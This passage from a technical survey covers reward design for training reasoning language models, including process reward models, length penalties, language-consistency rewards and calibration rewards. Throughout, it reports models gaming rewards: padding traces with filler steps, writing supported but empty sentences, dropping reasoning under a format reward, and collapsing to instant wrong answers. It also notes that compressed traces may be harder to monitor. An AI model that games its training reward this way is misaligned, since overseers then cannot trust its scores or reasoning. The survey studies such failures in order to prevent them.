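Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, compared feedback on final answers with feedback on individual steps in grade-school mathematics. Both gave about the same final accuracy, but getting the reasoning right as well required either feedback on steps or a reward model that imitated it. Among correct answers, their best system reduced the share with faulty reasoning from the previous best of 14.0% to 3.4%.

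In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to MATH problems and trained a PRM on them. For each test problem, they sampled 1,860 solutions and picked the one with the highest product of step scores. This solved 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for an ORM and 69.6% for a majority vote. They didn't use the PRM to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their result doesn't show that a PRM makes a good training reward.

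*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human labels with labels from rollouts, and used the resulting step rewards both to train a model and to select among its solutions. Training raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Selecting among the trained model's solutions then raised accuracy to 89.1% on GSM8K and 43.5% on MATH, where selection added more than twice as much as training.

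Training is the harder test of a PRM because the policy keeps changing in response to the scores. A PRM learns from a finite set of traces. Pan and colleagues point out that the PRM has to extrapolate as training moves the policy away from those traces, and that even a small change in wording can shift its score.

The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* lists PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts, partly because of reward hacking and the resources needed for retraining. It also reports that it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. The preprint says PRMs are good at reranking answers and guiding search, but that their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning was too small to justify the extra computation.

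### How filler earns reward

Suppose a PRM scores three steps at 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, and the middle step contains a serious error. The language model then adds five harmless filler steps, such as restating the question, each of which scores 0.9.

| Rule | Three steps | With five filler steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Product | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 |

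The filler leaves the minimum unchanged but more than triples the sum, although the error is still there. The mean also rises because the filler dilutes the bad step. The product falls, but it also penalizes long solutions that contain no errors. For example, twenty steps that each score 0.9 have a product of only 0.12.

Standard reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, so a designer who simply plugs in a PRM gets the first row. *Stop Summation* (2025) proposes maximising the expected minimum instead, in a method called PURE. The idea comes from selection, where the worst step often sets the score of a whole solution. To fit this into ordinary training code, PURE multiplies each score rᵢ by a weight that is largest for the lowest score:

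rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

When the temperature T is small, nearly all the weight falls on the worst step. With T = 0.1, the weighted scores in the example add up to about 0.20 with or without the filler.

In the PURE experiments, training on the plain sum collapsed almost immediately. With the minimum, models trained on PRM scores did about as well as models trained on checkable answers, and needed about 30% as many training steps. Adding an outcome reward by checking the answers for a tenth of the problems reduced reward hacking further and produced the best model.

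The minimum doesn't penalise filler, and a single mistaken low score from the PRM can determine the whole reward. If a PRM wrongly marks down 5% of sound steps, a flawless trace of twenty steps has a 64% chance of at least one bad mark. A model can most easily avoid this by writing fewer steps, which may mean leaving out reasoning that a reader needs.

### What shaping can and cannot change

Filler earns reward because a step can score well without getting any closer to a solution. Reinforcement learning had the same problem long before language models, when agents went round in circles to keep collecting a bonus for progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids it. Assign each state s a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising it looks, and reward only the change in potential:

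F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state and γ is the discount on later rewards. With γ = 1, the bonuses add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start) because the potentials in the middle cancel. If every finished response has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(start), which depends only on the prompt. Every rollout for that prompt therefore gets the same total bonus, and the best policy doesn't change.

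Suppose the potential is a judge's score for the reasoning so far, starting at 0 and returning to 0 when the response ends. In rollout A, the potential rises to 0.5 and then 0.9 before the response ends, so the bonuses are +0.5, +0.4 and −0.9. In rollout B, it rises to 0.1 and stays there until the response ends, so the bonuses are +0.1, 0 and −0.1. The bonuses add up to zero in both rollouts, so each rollout's total reward is still its outcome reward of 1.

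The bonuses can still speed up learning, because A's good steps get credit immediately instead of after the answer. They may also affect which policy training produces, since training stops long before the optimum. But where the outcome reward is the same for faithful and unfaithful reasoning, potential-based shaping can't make the optimal policy favour faithful reasoning. The designer could skip the final return to zero, which would leave A with 0.9 and B with 0.1. That favours A, but it changes the objective, so the guarantee no longer holds. An unsound trace that the judge wrongly scores highly would then earn as much as a sound one.

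Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards*, use a reward that cancels in the same way, although they derive it from a different theory. Each token earns the amount by which it raises the log-probability of the reference answer y:

vᵢ = log p(y | x, s₁…sᵢ) − log p(y | x, s₁…sᵢ₋₁)

In the earlier primes trace, the probability of 77 rose from 0.05 to 0.10, 0.40 and then 0.95. The three gains in log probability are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.87, and filler that leaves the probability unchanged gets no reward. Liu and colleagues use these gains as the main reward and don't subtract the final potential, so their reward favours traces that make the reference answer likely. This changes the training objective rather than just helping the model learn the original one faster.

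### A trained judge for proofs

Errors in individual steps matter most in proofs, where there may be no final number to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to grade whole proofs, then used its scores to reward a model that writes them. The verifier checks the whole proof for errors and omissions but gives a single score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or missing details, and 0 for a fatal flaw.

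Shao and colleagues first trained the verifier on proofs that mathematicians had graded, with a reward of 1 minus the distance between its grade and theirs. Like a reward for correct final answers, this can reinforce bad reasoning, because a verifier can give a bad proof the right grade while inventing the errors it reports. They therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported errors exist and justify the grade. Including its score in the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, as rated by the meta-verifier itself, without making the grades less accurate.

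The proof-writing model has to produce both a proof and an assessment of that proof. If the verifier gives the proof a grade of s and the model grades itself s′, the reward is

R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

where m is the meta-verifier's score for the assessment. A response in the wrong format gets nothing. With m = 1, the possible rewards include these.

| Proof | Self-assessment | Reward |
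|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | Rigorous | 1.00 |
| Minor errors | Minor errors | 0.62 |
| Minor errors | Rigorous | 0.50 |
| Fatal flaw | Fatal flaw | 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw | Rigorous | 0 |

The model earns some reward for admitting a fatal flaw in its proof but much more for finding and fixing it, which gives it a reason to check the proof before submitting it. As the model improved, its proofs became harder to grade, so the team ran many verifications of each new proof and used the results to label more training data for the verifier.

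Using a large amount of computing power to generate, check and refine proofs, the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. It also beat GPT-5-Thinking-High and Gemini 2.5 Pro on in-house competition problems, though the team's own verifier graded those proofs.

This is probably the best evidence that a learned judge of reasoning can work as a training reward. But the judge grades the model's output, meaning the proof and the self-assessment, rather than the trace before it. Someone looking for signs of cheating in the trace needs to know whether it was faithful, but a mathematician doesn't, because a rigorous proof shows that its conclusion is true however the model came up with it.

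### Rewarding steps that the evidence supports

Two groups published methods called FaithRL in 2026. Both train models to answer questions from supplied documents, and both call a step faithful if the evidence supports it. A step can meet this standard without reflecting the model's own computation. For example, a model could remember an answer from pretraining, then write sentences that cite the right documents, and pass every check. If it wrote that it remembered the answer, it would be more honest about its computation but could fail the checks.

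Gui and colleagues' *FaithRL* uses questions that require several facts. For example, to find the year the writer of "Crazy Little Thing Called Love" died, a model needs two facts, that Freddie Mercury wrote the song and that he died in 1991. These facts form the evidence set. A judge, Llama-3.3-70B, checks whether each sentence of the reasoning draws only on facts in the set. The answer determines the advantage of the whole response, and the judge's check of each sentence then filters that advantage.

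| | Supported step | Unsupported step |
|---|---|---|
| Response scored above its group's average | Full reinforcement | None |
| Response scored at or below the average | No penalty | Full penalty |

This filter would not affect D's correct list and would give B's ramble no credit. But it only multiplies an existing advantage, so it has no effect when every response in the group earns the same outcome reward, however much their reasoning differs.

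Gui and colleagues also change the outcome reward so that the model can refuse to answer. Some questions lack a document that the answer requires, and "I don't know" is then the correct response. If the starting model is right at a rate of x₀ and wrong at a rate of y₀, a correct response earns +y₀, an unnecessary refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −x₀. For Qwen2.5-7B on MuSiQue, one of the test sets, the starting rates are 0.592 and 0.163. On a question that can be answered, guessing beats refusing when the chance p of being right satisfies

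0.163p > 0.592(1 − p)

which means p must be above about 78%. This is also how often the starting model was right when it didn't refuse unnecessarily. The reward therefore favours an attempt only when the model is more likely to be right than it used to be on average.

GRPO's normalisation weakens this. If a group contains only right answers and refusals, or only right and wrong answers, the advantages depend on the number of each, not on the sizes of the rewards. The sizes matter only when all three outcomes appear. In a group with one of each, the right answer gets an advantage of +0.94, the refusal +0.44 and the wrong answer −1.38. The TruthRL baseline's rewards of +1, 0 and −1 would give the refusal an advantage of zero.

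Gui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on MuSiQue and tested them on three question-answering datasets. The baselines included GRPO, TruthRL, supervised training on refusals, confidence thresholds and two methods that reward factual accuracy. For Qwen, overall correctness was almost the same with GRPO (82.8%) and their method (82.4%), but wrong answers fell from 14.4% with GRPO to 7.3% with their method.

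| Qwen2.5-7B | Answerable: right | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.3% | 18.7% | 32.0% | 86.3% |
| GRPO | 78.2% | 16.2% | 5.5% | 87.5% |
| TruthRL | 73.3% | 9.7% | 17.1% | 91.1% |
| FaithRL (Gui) | 70.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 94.1% |

So the method made the model more cautious. It refused about a fifth of the questions it could have answered, and more than a third on MuSiQue. That may be worthwhile in medicine but not in a search engine. The Llama results show the same pattern, but the gain on unanswerable questions was large enough to raise overall correctness from 80.7% to 84.3%. The method also beat every baseline on the combined truthful helpfulness score, but the reward directly targets that score. With the Qwen figures, each percentage point of wrong answers cancels about 4.2 points of right ones in the score.

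With the new outcome reward alone, Qwen got 79.8% right and 8.8% wrong. Adding the step filter improved both numbers, but using the filter without the new reward lowered correctness to 77.8%. The share of supported steps, which GRPO had barely changed, rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during training.

The method also did somewhat better than GRPO on mathematics, which neither had trained on. In correct GSM8K answers, 79.5% of steps matched the reference solution, compared with 72.7% for GRPO. In wrong answers, 42.6% matched, compared with 55.4% for GRPO. This comparison leaves out the starting model, so it doesn't show whether the method improved the reasoning or just damaged it less than GRPO did.

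### When supported sentences become filler

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) introduced the other FaithRL in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*. They worked with smaller models that already wrote reasoning traces, and found that GRPO made the answers of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model better supported but its reasoning less so. Their reward therefore scores each sentence of the trace. A sentence gets +1 if the final answer is right and HHEM-2.1, a small checking model, classifies the sentence as supported by the document. Otherwise it gets −1.

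Nie and colleagues calculate each token's advantage by subtracting the average reward of all reasoning tokens in the group from that token's reward. For example, a group might contain two responses, each with three sentences of equal length. The first answers correctly but its middle sentence is unsupported, and the second answers wrongly. The rewards are +1, −1, +1 and −1, −1, −1, with an average of −0.33. The two supported sentences in the first response get an advantage of +1.33, and every other sentence gets −0.67. Unlike Gui's filter, this method penalises sound steps in a wrong answer as heavily as unsupported ones. However, it can still give sentences different advantages when every answer in the group is right.

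The models learned to exploit the sentence scores by writing statements that were true to the document but added nothing. Nie and colleagues responded by penalizing repeated meaning. A program compares each supported sentence with the earlier ones and deducts 0.2 from its score if it is very similar to one of them. Further sentences that repeat the same one lose 0.4, 0.6 and so on, until they earn nothing. A separate penalty discourages repeated phrases.

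When the checker finds an unsupported sentence, the method also has the model resample, writing a new continuation from just before that sentence. Nie and colleagues say the shared beginning effectively receives the average reward of the two versions, while the continuations are compared with each other. For the DeepSeek model, the new version received a higher reward than the original 83% of the time.

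Here are the averages over five question-answering datasets. Support is the share of final answers that a judge found consistent with the document, and accuracy is an F1 score for overlap with the reference answer.

| Model | Before training: support / accuracy | GRPO | FaithRL (Nie) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2 / 44.9 | 77.3 / 38.7 | 79.8 / 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3 / 60.2 | 80.0 / 63.7 | 83.5 / 65.1 |
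| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 / 69.3 | 81.8 / 69.9 | 91.5 / 73.7 |

It also did better on average than supervised fine-tuning, distillation from a larger model, self-correction and FSPO, an earlier method with step-level scores. Comparing a bad step with a resampled replacement seems to have been much more useful than just labelling it as bad, so the sentence rewards don't explain most of the gain. Without resampling, support for the DeepSeek model's answers fell to 67.2%, about ten points below plain GRPO. Removing the penalty for repeated meaning lowered it only to 77.9%.

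The reasoning also improved. On NewsQA, unsupported sentences in the DeepSeek model's correct answers fell from 21.0% to 7.5%, as scored by a different judge from the one used in training. Nie and colleagues also tried to find the sentences that mattered to the answer by removing sentences one at a time and measuring how much less predictable the answer became. Among the sentences identified this way, unsupported ones fell from 19.3% to 5.0%. This comes closer than a check against the document to testing what the answer depended on, but it doesn't show whether the answer depended on the trace more than before.

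Unsupported sentences may do harm even when the answer is right. Nie and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new questions around such sentences, and the DeepSeek model gave unsupported answers to 59.5% of them. That suggests some of the errors reflect real misreadings. The figure is hard to interpret, though, because the team told GPT-5.2 to make the questions misleading and kept the most damaging of every five. A fair comparison would need equally tricky questions built around supported sentences.

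### Search agents

A model that uses a search engine can make more kinds of mistakes. It can search for something unrelated to its reasoning, ignore the results, or give an answer that its reasoning never reached. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured all three in *Beyond Correctness*. They found that Search-R1, an agent trained only on whether its answers were right, usually searched for what its reasoning called for but often used the results poorly.

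They added two small terms to the outcome reward: 0.05 for reasoning that uses the search results and 0.02 for an answer that appears in the reasoning just before it. A simple text match checks the second. For the first, they trained a 14-billion-parameter judge on 24,000 labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The judge agreed with one of the researchers on 91 of 100 examples. They trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, with PPO. The table gives averages over seven datasets.

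| Reward | Correct answers | Uses the results | Answer appears in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only (Search-R1) | 0.431 | 0.608 | 0.808 |
| Answer and format | 0.436 | 0.363 | 0.150 |
| Answer and use of results, added later | 0.447 | 0.697 | 0.869 |
| Answer and use of results, from the start | 0.433 | 0.766 | not reported |

In the second row, a seemingly harmless reward for correct formatting left accuracy about the same but nearly eliminated the reasoning. In one trace, the agent writes that it needs to find out who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics and then immediately answers Wilhelm Röntgen.

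The last two rows differ only in when the other term was added to the answer reward. Xu and colleagues got the best accuracy by using the answer reward alone for one pass through the training data and then phasing in the other term. Adding it from the start raised the score for using the search results but lowered accuracy, which they describe as reward hacking. Accuracy was still no worse than Search-R1's, so this could also be an ordinary trade-off. It is hard to tell from these figures, because the same judge supplied the reward and measured the use of search results. Neither term tests whether the results or the reasoning caused the answer.

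### Support is not truth

Rewarding support also assumes that the documents are right. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document saying that the novel *1984* came out in 1949. An answer that it was *written* in 1949 stays close to the document but is wrong, because Orwell wrote it in 1948. A model that learns only to stick to its sources can become worse at noticing such errors.

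Ma and colleagues trained a reward model to judge whether the documents support a sentence, reason about what that implies, and only then decide whether the sentence is true. Human annotators had labelled support and truth separately for answers to queries from a Tencent search engine. After supervised training, the model's F1 score for finding incorrect sentences was 0.34, compared with 0.32 for an ordinary PRM and 0.26 for an ORM. Reinforcement learning raised the score slightly further, but only when the model earned extra reward for catching incorrect sentences. With a reward for correct labels alone, the score fell, probably because most of the sentences were true.

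An F1 score of 0.34 means that even the best of these judges missed many false sentences, flagged many true ones, or both. Using that judge as a reward alongside a separate judge of usefulness still improved answer correctness by up to 30.3%. A noisy judge can help on average, but its score for a single step is weak evidence that the step is true.

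## Rewarding brevity, language and stated confidence

When a property is easy to compute, a program can score it without a judge. It can count tokens, identify the language of a word, or compare a stated confidence with whether the answer was right. These scores take little compute and are precise, but they ignore most of the trace's content. A reward based on token count gives the same score to a model that halves its trace by cutting repetition and one that halves it by no longer checking its work.

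### Three ways to charge for length

R1-Zero's responses grew longer throughout training, and someone has to pay for every token. Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in January 2025, therefore learned from a reward that compares each response with the others for the same prompt. If ℓ is the length of a response, and ℓ_min and ℓ_max are the shortest and longest lengths in its group, then

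λ = 0.5 − (ℓ − ℓ_min) / (ℓ_max − ℓ_min)

A right answer earns a length reward λ, which falls from +0.5 for the shortest response to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong answer gets λ only when λ is negative, so it earns no bonus for being short.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user choose the length. They add an instruction such as "Think for 800 tokens" to the prompt, and the reward for a response of n tokens is

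r = c − α · |n_target − n|

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is 0.0003. This version, L1-Exact, penalises a response for being too short as well as too long. A second version, L1-Max, treats the target as a limit:

r = c · clip(α(n_target − n) + 0.5, 0, 1)

Here clip keeps the result between 0 and 1. A right answer that slightly exceeds the limit still beats a wrong one.

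Li, Duo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, charge for length only when every rollout for a prompt is right:

r = c − g · clip((ℓ − ℓ_med) / (ℓ_max − ℓ_med), 0, 1)

The gate g is 1 if all the rollouts are right and 0 otherwise, and ℓ_med is the group's median length. Length is measured over the whole response, because the model could otherwise avoid the penalty by moving its reasoning into the final answer.

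Suppose a model gives four right answers to a prompt. The table adds Kimi's λ at full weight. For both versions of L1, it uses a target of 800 tokens and the same α.

| Length in tokens | Kimi k1.5 | L1-Exact | L1-Max | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.50 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 1.0 |
| 600 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| 800 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| 1,200 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.0 |

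If the 400-token answer is wrong, the gate closes and the last column becomes 0, 1, 1 and 1. Kimi's formula still subtracts 0.5 from the longest answer's reward, although the prompt is evidently hard enough for the extra reasoning to have helped.

The gated penalty applies only to groups where every answer is right. The outcome reward alone provides no training signal in those groups, so the two never conflict within a group. Habits the model learns on easy problems can still carry over to hard ones.

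### What the savings cost in accuracy

Li and colleagues trained MiMo-7B-RL, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from Xiaomi, on mathematics problems. On AIME, accuracy fell by 0.3 points when responses became 18.8% shorter, by 1.5 points when they became 28.4% shorter, and by 2.7 points when they became 37.5% shorter. Penalties that began at one fixed length for every problem shortened the responses more slowly. Cutting responses off at the target length destabilised training and made the average response longer.

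According to the abstract, the savings are 20–40% "with comparable or higher accuracy", but the larger savings and the higher accuracy came at different points in training. After 15 steps of compression, Qwen3-30B-A3B's responses were 21% shorter and its accuracy had fallen by less than a point. Further training on answers alone restored the accuracy but reduced the saving to 10%. After a second round of both kinds of training, the model was over a point more accurate than at the start, but its responses were only 3% shorter. MiMo-7B-RL also finished about a point more accurate, with responses 3% shorter. A developer who wants the full saving should therefore expect slightly lower accuracy.

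Responses also became shorter outside mathematics. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they shrank by 34.8% and accuracy fell by 0.4 points. On a coding benchmark, they shrank by 31.8% and accuracy rose by 3.7 points, but that gain came from programs that had previously hit the length limit and now fit within it.

Aggarwal and Welleck trained a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters. L1-Exact scored about 1% below a model trained with the same limit of roughly 4,000 tokens but no length reward. L1-Max matched that model, often with far fewer tokens than L1-Exact. On mathematics problems, the average length was within about 3% of the target, but overshoots and undershoots partly cancel in that figure. The root-mean-square error, where they can't cancel, was 18%. The Korean company Naver also used the method, training with L1-Exact for about 300 steps and then L1-Max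 for about 100, according to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025).

Several 2026 methods adjust the pressure on response length to suit the problem. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) finds that length affects accuracy mainly on questions the model can solve some of the time. This makes sense because the model can solve an easy question at almost any length but can't solve a hopeless one at any. The method uses sampled responses to estimate whether each question benefits from more or less reasoning. *ADaPT* (2026) gives one reward for choosing between a quick answer and slow reasoning, and a separate one for being right. *ExpThink* (2026) reduces the reward for wordy answers and also changes how advantages are calculated.

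| Method | Length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ExpThink | about 7,300 to 2,600 tokens | about 55% to over 65% |
| To Think or Not to Think | 37% shorter | up to 4% higher |
| ADaPT, on Qwen2.5-7B | 1,540 to 1,031 tokens | 63.1% to 62.7% |
| Li and colleagues, on MiMo-7B-RL | 37.5% shorter | 2.7 points lower |

*ExpThink* has the most striking result, a 64% cut in response length with rising accuracy. But the model was also learning mathematics during training, so the higher accuracy doesn't mean that brevity helped. The test, AMC23, also has only 40 problems. A variant that kept the reduced reward but not the new advantages is a more useful comparison. It reached about 63% accuracy and still used 4,600 tokens.

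These rows come from different models and problems, so they can't be used to rank the methods. But they suggest that a third of the tokens in many reasoning traces can be removed with little loss of accuracy.

### When the penalty is too strong

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports training a one-billion-parameter Llama model with a plain penalty of 0.005 per token. After 50 steps, its average response to GSM8K problems had dropped from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy from 53.9% to 35.6%. The average reward still rose, from 0.539 − 0.005 × 78.4 = 0.147 to 0.356 − 0.005 × 29.4 = 0.209. The penalty for 200 tokens cancels the reward for a correct answer, so the model raised its average reward by shortening its responses, even though it then failed problems that needed longer ones. L1-Exact's penalty per token is about a seventeenth as large.

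The right strength for a length penalty can also change during training. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) tracked the correlation between length and correctness under two kinds of penalty. Early on, shorter responses to a prompt were more likely to be correct, so the penalty and the answer reward both favored them. The correlation then weakened, but the penalty continued to favor shorter responses. Stronger penalties also reduced accuracy more for the same reduction in length. In *ExpThink*, the harshest setting cut responses from about 7,600 tokens to under 500 within 100 steps, and accuracy fell from 55% to below 35%.

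One remedy is to adjust the length penalty automatically. *LEASH*, by Li, Ma and colleagues, treats length as a constraint, so the penalty can grow when responses exceed the target and shrink when they don't. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) drops the explicit penalty and has the model solve several problems in the same limited space. It argues that length penalties work against the accuracy reward and lead to truncated, wrong outputs. This fits the cases above but is too strong as a general claim, since L1-Max matched its comparison model.

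Even with the gated penalty, every model that Li and colleagues tried began to give wrong answers immediately, with no reasoning, after enough compression training. They suggest that the model learns to fail in order to avoid the length penalty. The reward formula doesn't fully support this, because a wrong answer earns 0 and a right one never earns less. The collapse more likely comes from how GRPO computes advantages. Once the model also answers hard problems briefly and every rollout on them fails, all the advantages there are zero, so nothing pushes the model back towards reasoning. Li and colleagues recommend stopping training as soon as accuracy starts a sustained decline.

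### What disappears with the extra tokens

In the primes example, a recount would have caught the missing 19 in rollout D. But recounting uses tokens on every problem and changes the answer on only a few, so a model trained with a length penalty may well learn to skip it.

Shorter reasoning traces use different wording. Aggarwal and Welleck found that words suggesting self-correction and checking were about half as frequent, relative to length, in 512-token responses as in 4,096-token ones. Words suggesting exploration of an idea were mostly more frequent in the short responses. Li and colleagues found that "but" and "however" became rarer during compression and returned during later training on answers alone. Notes such as "cosine even, sine odd" also replaced full sentences. A mathematician can follow these notes, but other readers may not.

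A length penalty treats useful and useless checks of similar length the same, as with the two near-identical checks in Du and colleagues' geometry solution. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore sets the penalty for each chunk of the trace according to its role. It also describes an earlier method, REA-RL, which uses a small model and an extra reward to preserve useful reflection. Both approaches again require a way to judge which steps matter.

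Compressing a trace may also make it less useful to a monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* uses the penalty from Li and colleagues to create a model for studying how to reverse this effect.

The best evidence that a length reward changes how a model reasons, and not just how much it writes, comes from a coding agent, a model that fixes software by repeatedly editing files and running tests. Li and colleagues used a length reward to shorten a model's responses on mathematics, code and logic tasks without tools. When the same model then worked as an agent, its average number of rounds of tool use fell from 110 to 96, while its success rate fell slightly, from 73.4% to 72.3%. The reward did not depend on the number of rounds, so the model had learned to act differently as well as to write less.

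It is still unclear what compression removes from ordinary traces. Li and colleagues describe compression as a sign that the model has internalised a skill. A simple test would be to make the model answer immediately, before and after compression. If its immediate answers improve, it may now do internally what it used to write out. If they don't, but its short traces still lead to correct answers, the missing text was probably filler. An experimenter could also test whether the model has stopped checking its work by inserting an arithmetic error halfway through a trace and comparing how often the model detects it before and after compression.

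### Keeping the trace in one language

DeepSeek added its language reward in response to R1-Zero's language switching. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the model's reasoning, places the reward in the reinforcement learning stage that followed the first fine-tuning. The score is simply the share of words in the trace that belong to the target language:

r_language = (words in the target language) / (all words in the trace)

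DeepSeek scored each trace by the fraction of its words that were in the language of the question, and added this score to the reward for a correct answer. For example, if an English question leads to a trace with 180 English words and 20 Chinese ones, the score is 0.9.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports an experiment in which the DeepSeek team trained a distilled 7-billion-parameter model with and without the reward. Without it, the traces mixed languages more and more, while with it they stayed consistent. Accuracy on the mathematics benchmark was comparable, and coding performance was slightly worse with the reward. The team accepted this loss because people found the output easier to read. Because the model was small and distilled, the loss could be different for the full R1.

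An outcome reward can favour one language because the model reasons better in it. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found that GRPO pulled traces back towards the language that dominated pretraining, and that performance in low-resource languages fell sharply. Traces in the dominant language probably have a higher q(z), meaning they are more likely to lead to a right answer. A language reward may therefore reduce accuracy only a little in English but more in a language the model knows poorly, where keeping the trace readable for the user means making the model reason in its weaker language.

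The reward does not directly depend on whether a trace is faithful. The false merge-sort trace would receive the full reward, and so would a list of unrelated English words. Language consistency is still useful to a monitor that reads only English.

The slight loss in coding performance may mean that mixing languages helped the model reason, though variation between training runs could also explain it. A more direct test would be to translate the non-English passages in a language-mixing model's traces into English and let the model continue from there. If it did worse, that would show that the reward removes something the model uses, rather than just a surface feature.

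### A reward for calibrated confidence

A model trained only on right answers has no reason to admit doubt. A guess that is right 10% of the time earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore ask the model to state its confidence q, from 0 to 1, along with its answer. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses the reward

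R = c − (q − c)²

where c is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have used since 1950 to grade forecasts.

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

E[R] = p · [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) · q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

This works because the model can control q, and the expected reward in the last form is highest when q = p, where it equals p². If the model is right 60% of the time, its expected reward is 0.20 when it states full confidence (q = 1) and 0.36 when it states 0.6. Understating confidence lowers the expected reward as much as overstating it by the same amount, so stating 0.4 or 0.8 gives an expected reward of 0.32.

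The reward also favors the answer most likely to be right, since p² rises with p. If one candidate answer has a 60% chance of being right and another 30%, stating the right confidence earns 0.36 on average for the first and 0.09 for the second. Earlier methods rewarded calibration alone, so a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Under RLCR, this earns 0, less than the average reward for stating the right confidence in an answer with some chance of being right.

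Some scoring rules can still reward a model for answering wrongly on purpose. The logarithmic score also favours accurate probabilities, but its penalties have no limit. If it replaced the squared error, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 even at the correct confidence, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. The model would do better with the deliberately wrong answer whenever its chance of being right was below about 65%.

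### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model often had good reason to be unsure. They also trained a model on correctness alone, and a classifier to predict when that model was right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by stated confidence and measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For both ECE and the Brier score, lower is better. The last two columns are averages over six other datasets.

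| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model in the second row was wrong on 37% of the questions, so its score is what it would get by claiming certainty every time. RLCR nearly eliminated this overconfidence on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by less than a point. On the other datasets, confidence remained poorly calibrated, though better than with any other method.

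RLCR's ECE of 0.03 is weak evidence that the model can tell right answers from wrong ones. If the model had stated 62%, its average success rate, for every answer, its ECE would have been about zero and its Brier score 0.24, not far from the 0.21 that RLCR achieved. Much of the improvement could therefore come from learning that average. But some of it must come from telling right answers from wrong ones, because the RLCR model gives a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 69% of the time. The model trained on correctness alone did no better than chance at this.

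The results on mathematics were more mixed. RLCR reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. The separate classifier matched that ECE and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones (78% against 67%). RLCR caught up with the classifier after fine-tuning on 500 examples that included uncertainty analyses from DeepSeek-R1, but this fine-tuning lowered accuracy on other subjects to 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for the model trained on correctness alone.

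More accurate confidence estimates can also improve answers when the model has several attempts. Damani and colleagues sampled many responses and weighted each one's vote by its stated confidence, which beat a plain majority vote.

### Does the model reason about its uncertainty?

RLCR also asks the model to analyze its uncertainty in writing before it states its confidence as a number, so the improvement could come from the written analysis or from the reward. Damani and colleagues separated the two effects.

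| Method | ECE on HotpotQA | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.37 | 92 |
| Correctness only, with analysis | 0.34 | 224 |
| RLCR without analysis | 0.09 | 113 |
| RLCR with analysis | 0.03 | 249 |

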